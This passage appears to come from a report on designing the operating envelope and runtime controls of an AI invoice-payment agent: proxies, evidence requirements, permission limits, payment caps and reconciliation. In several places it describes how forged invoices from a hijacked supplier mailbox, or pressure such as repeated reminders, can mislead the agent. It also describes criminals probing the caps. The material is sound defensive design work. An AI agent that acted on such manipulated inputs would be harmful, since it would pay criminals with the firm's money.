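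| Scope of testing | Under which conditions did the agent work? | No, because testers choose the value |
| Statement to users and regulators | When can people rely on the agent? | No, but readers must know that nothing checks it |

The case for excluding unobservable attributes is right about the gate, because a firm should not say it enforces a condition that the gate cannot evaluate.

Leaving a condition out of the envelope harms testing. Richard and colleagues suggest that testers who cannot list everything an agent might do could instead sample from a declared operational space and measure their coverage against it. If that space omits hijacked mailboxes, testers could report full coverage without testing a single such case. The omission would carry over into the certificate that Tuan and Sanyal propose, which ties a particular version of an agent to its test evidence.

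Measured accuracy also depends on the proportions of the test cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the proportions found in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7 per cent.

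Wiesbrock's solution is to assign a probability to each combination of conditions in the ODD and draw test cases accordingly. Nobody could maintain a table of every combination, so the writer specifies how common each condition is and how some depend on others, and software calculates the probabilities of the combinations. The method was developed for systems such as obstacle detection on automated trains, but the reasoning also applies to invoices.

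Even with the right proportions, an average can hide failures in rare cases, as with the monitor that never reported ice. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train's detector that misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin but still roughly meets its target on average. The detector should meet the target for each group separately. To apply that standard, the firm needs to include fraud as a separate condition in its test plan, even though the gate cannot observe it.

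Probabilities are much less useful for the gate. Knowing that one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent gives the firm a starting value for the error formula, but does not help it identify which invoice to stop. The fraud rate may also change, because criminals respond to what works. A firm that pays one false invoice can expect more, whereas the frequency of snow does not depend on how well a railway detects it.

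A statement telling users what the agent cannot detect is useful because they may know things the monitor doesn't. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* argues that makers should convey a system's true capabilities and limitations so that users do not misuse it. An employee who hears that a supplier's mailbox has been hacked can hold its invoices if they know the agent cannot detect the hack. "The agent cannot recognise a hijacked mailbox, so accounts staff must confirm new bank details by telephone" would help that employee, whereas "The agent pays only reliable suppliers" would mislead them.

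### Conditions that matter to people but not to the model

An easily observed attribute can also be the wrong one to list. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people describe an operating domain by what they themselves find difficult, such as fog or rain, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers and may fail under other conditions. Their example is a piece of street art on a building that an object detector identified as a bus, a case that no limit on fog or rain would have excluded.

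Ryan and McDermid expect that a more detailed human description, with more test cases and training data, would fix only some of these gaps and might make engineers too confident. They propose examining the trained model to find out where it works, comparing the result with the human description, and monitoring for the differences. They would retrain the model only when a gap is dangerous and engineers have no better remedy, since retraining can change where the model works and make some of the safety work out of date. They are unsure how feasible their proposal is.

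"Reliable source" is a human description too. In the experiments on conflicting sources, language models responded to how credible a source looked, so the invoice agent may treat a good imitation as reliable. To look for gaps between the description and what the agent responds to, the firm could change one feature of a test invoice at a time, such as the logo, tone or number of reminders, and record when the agent's decision changes. It might find that a third reminder misleads the agent more easily than anything in the written envelope.

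This finding would help the firm decide what to put in the envelope, but it would not make a supplier's honesty observable. The firm would still have to decide how the gate should handle a quality it cannot observe.

### Four ways to treat an unobservable attribute

#### Use a proxy with a margin

The gate can check an observable proxy in place of an unobservable attribute. *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* describes how to learn such a check for systems whose inner workings are hidden. Its monitors use a series of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain. For the invoice agent, the gate might treat a supplier account number that has not changed for a year as a proxy for a reliable source.

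The main drawback of a proxy is needless stops, because its limit needs a margin for error. The proxy will also miss some cases. For the truck, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests tracking how often the system misses snowfall after deployment. If the rate is too high, the manufacturer could narrow the ODD or change the sensors. The firm could track missed frauds in the same way, but it would need a source other than the proxy to find them.

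#### Demand evidence

The firm can require evidence that makes the attribute observable, such as a telephone call to the supplier or a colleague's record of the delivery. The evidence must come from outside the channel that a dishonest person controls and arrive before the payment.

*What Can Be Enforced?* illustrates why the order matters. A gate that only allows or blocks actions cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because nobody can retract the payment if the confirmation never comes. Software that holds the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce it.

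Honest people bear most of the lost time and delay. Confirming all 70 weekly payments at 5 euros a call would cost 18,200 euros a year. Confirming only changes of bank details would cost 100 euros a year if 20 suppliers changed banks. The cheaper rule would not protect against a supplier that was dishonest from the start.

#### Limit permissions

The firm can restrict what the agent may do so that the attribute's value matters less. Nolte and colleagues describe a car that has lost its view to the rear and should therefore avoid changing lanes. The car still cannot detect a vehicle approaching from behind, but that matters less if it stays in its lane.

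If the agent can pay only account numbers already on the payee list, an attacker who hijacks a mailbox cannot redirect a payment by sending a new account number. Payment caps are weaker, since they allow the harm but limit its size. These limits make the agent less useful, because someone else has to do the work it may no longer do.

#### State the assumption and audit afterwards

When the other treatments cost too much or leave some risk, the firm can write down its assumptions and check later whether they were true, though the check cannot undo harm already done. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) notes that tools that record what agents do are inherently retrospective and do not directly influence an agent while it works.

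An audit is therefore reasonable for a small payment but poorly suited to the salary list, which nobody can recall once it has reached the wrong person. It also needs to be combined with a limit on permissions, because the firm could otherwise lose any amount before the audit. The limit is not enough by itself, since a small fraud could continue for years without an audit.

### When the value is unknown

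The gate also needs a rule for when it has no value for an attribute, which happens when a lookup fails and always happens for an attribute that nobody can observe. The researchers on distributed awareness for cars count missing information as outside the ODD, but an agent that applied this rule to the supplier's honesty would never pay an invoice.

Refusing is best when the harm would be large and irreversible. For example, if the harness cannot determine who will receive an email with the salary list attached, it should not send the email, even though this will sometimes delay an accountant who has a legitimate reason to send it.

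Asking someone helps if they have information the monitor lacks. The supplier can confirm its own bank details, but there is no point in asking the employee who submitted a false invoice whether it is genuine. Approval by reflex is a problem here too. Richard and colleagues recommend recording why officers reject recommendations as well as how often.

Proceeding within a cap is best for frequent, small decisions. The 5-euro cost of a check, which set the threshold for holding a doubtful invoice, also determines the cap. If one unconfirmed invoice in 100 is fraudulent, a check is worth its cost only on invoices above 500 euros, so the agent could pay smaller ones without a check and hold the larger ones. If only one in 1,000 is fraudulent, the break-even amount rises to 5,000 euros, which is above the firm's payment limit, so checking would never pay for itself.

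The firm therefore needs a good estimate of how common fraud is, which takes a lot of audited payments. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for the number of cases needed to estimate a failure rate *p* to within a margin *d*. At 95 per cent confidence it is

*n* ≥ (1.96 / *d*)² × *p*.

To estimate a rate of about 1 per cent to within half a percentage point, the firm would have to audit 1,537 payments, which would take about five months at ten payments a day. Until then it should choose a cautious value.

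Criminals can also exploit whichever rule is most lenient. Once they learn that the agent pays up to 500 euros without a check, they will send invoices for 490. The cap therefore has to apply to the total of all unchecked payments as well as to each one, or the agent could pay 490 euros many times over. If a failed lookup leads to more lenient treatment than a negative result, criminals will try to make the lookup fail.

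### What the weekly check finds

Some attributes get a value only after the agent has acted. Suppose the payee list holds only names, so on Friday the agent pays the stationery supplier's 1,840-euro invoice to the criminal's account. A week later, the firm reconciles its payments, which means comparing them with another set of records.

Comparing the firm's books with the bank statement reveals nothing, because the bank sent exactly the amount recorded. But the supplier's statement of account still lists the invoice as unpaid, and the firm learns that the email was fraudulent. The email's reliability was verifiable, but it was not observable when the agent made the payment.

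The firm should get the statement through a channel other than the hijacked mailbox, since a criminal who controls the mailbox could send a false statement that shows the invoice as paid.

Until the check, the caps limit the loss. If the agent may pay up to 2,000 euros at a time and make ten payments a day, and the firm checks every seven days, the most it can lose between checks is

2,000 euros × 10 payments × 7 days = 140,000 euros.

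This is a worst case in which every payment goes to a criminal at the full amount. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, the expected loss would be 140 euros a week. The worst case still matters because a criminal who finds a method that works will repeat it, so frauds are not independent.

Three copies of the agent without a shared tally could lose 420,000 euros. The calculation also assumes that the check finds every fraud and that the firm stops paying at once. If the staff need three more days to go through the statements while the agent keeps working, the limit rises to 200,000 euros.

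A cap on the total would reduce the worst case. Suppose the firm normally pays eight invoices a day, five days a week, averaging 400 euros each, or 16,000 euros a week. A weekly cap of 20,000 euros would rarely interfere with business, but it would cut the worst case by a factor of seven. The cap should apply to any seven consecutive days. If it reset every Monday and the firm reconciled on Thursdays, the agent could pay out 20,000 euros on Friday and another 20,000 on Monday, before the next check.

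The check can also show that the envelope needs changing. After finding the fraud, the firm could add account numbers to the payee list, just as the truck's manufacturer might change a sensor that has missed too many snowfalls.

### The invoice agent's envelope, rewritten

The firm can now rewrite each of the five attributes as something the harness enforces, plus any remaining assumption and a later check on that assumption.

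| Attribute | What the harness enforces | Treatment | Remaining assumption | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment amount | At most 2,000 euros a payment, ten payments a day and 20,000 euros in any seven days | Read directly | The caps suit the firm's business | Yearly review |
| Payee | Account number matches the payee list | Value from accounts staff | Staff entered the right number | Supplier statements, weekly |
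| Source of the invoice | Purchase order matches, and new bank details wait for a call to a number already on file | Evidence and limited permissions | Nobody has taken over the supplier's telephone as well | Supplier statements, weekly |
| Request | Comes from an accounts login, another employee has recorded the delivery, and each supplier has a monthly cap | Proxy, evidence and limited permissions | The two employees are not working together | Stock count, quarterly |
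| Records | Agent gets a purchase order's number, supplier and amount, but cannot open the folder | Limited permissions | Invoices contain nothing sensitive | Sample of invoices read, monthly |

The rules for unknown values differ by attribute. If the harness cannot parse the amount, it refuses the payment. If the account number is not on the list or the supplier does not answer the phone, the invoice waits for a person in accounts. If only the delivery record is missing, the agent may pay up to 100 euros, with a monthly limit of 500 euros on all such payments, because chasing a colleague about a small order costs more than it is likely to save.

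The hijacked mailbox now causes a delay and a phone call. The criminal's account number does not match the list, so the harness holds the 1,840-euro invoice. The supplier then tells the caller that it has not changed banks.

The colleague's sick note is still in the wrong folder, but its text no longer reaches the model because the agent asks for a purchase order by number and receives three fields. The agent still reads incoming invoices, and a few of those may be sensitive. A clinic's invoice, for example, might name the employee it treated. The firm can send that clinic's invoices straight to a person, and the monthly sample may reveal other suppliers that need the same rule.

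Collusion is the hardest case to control, because a bill for paper that never arrived still passes if a second employee records the delivery. The weekly reconciliation will not find it either, because the supplier did issue the invoice and receive the money.

Only the quarterly stock count might expose the fraud, so the weekly check no longer limits the loss. Over 13 weeks, the general cap would allow payments of 260,000 euros. A cap of 2,000 euros a month for the stationery supplier limits the loss between counts to 6,000 euros. Paper also gets used up, so the count may not show whether a delivery arrived, and in that case the cap is the firm's main protection.
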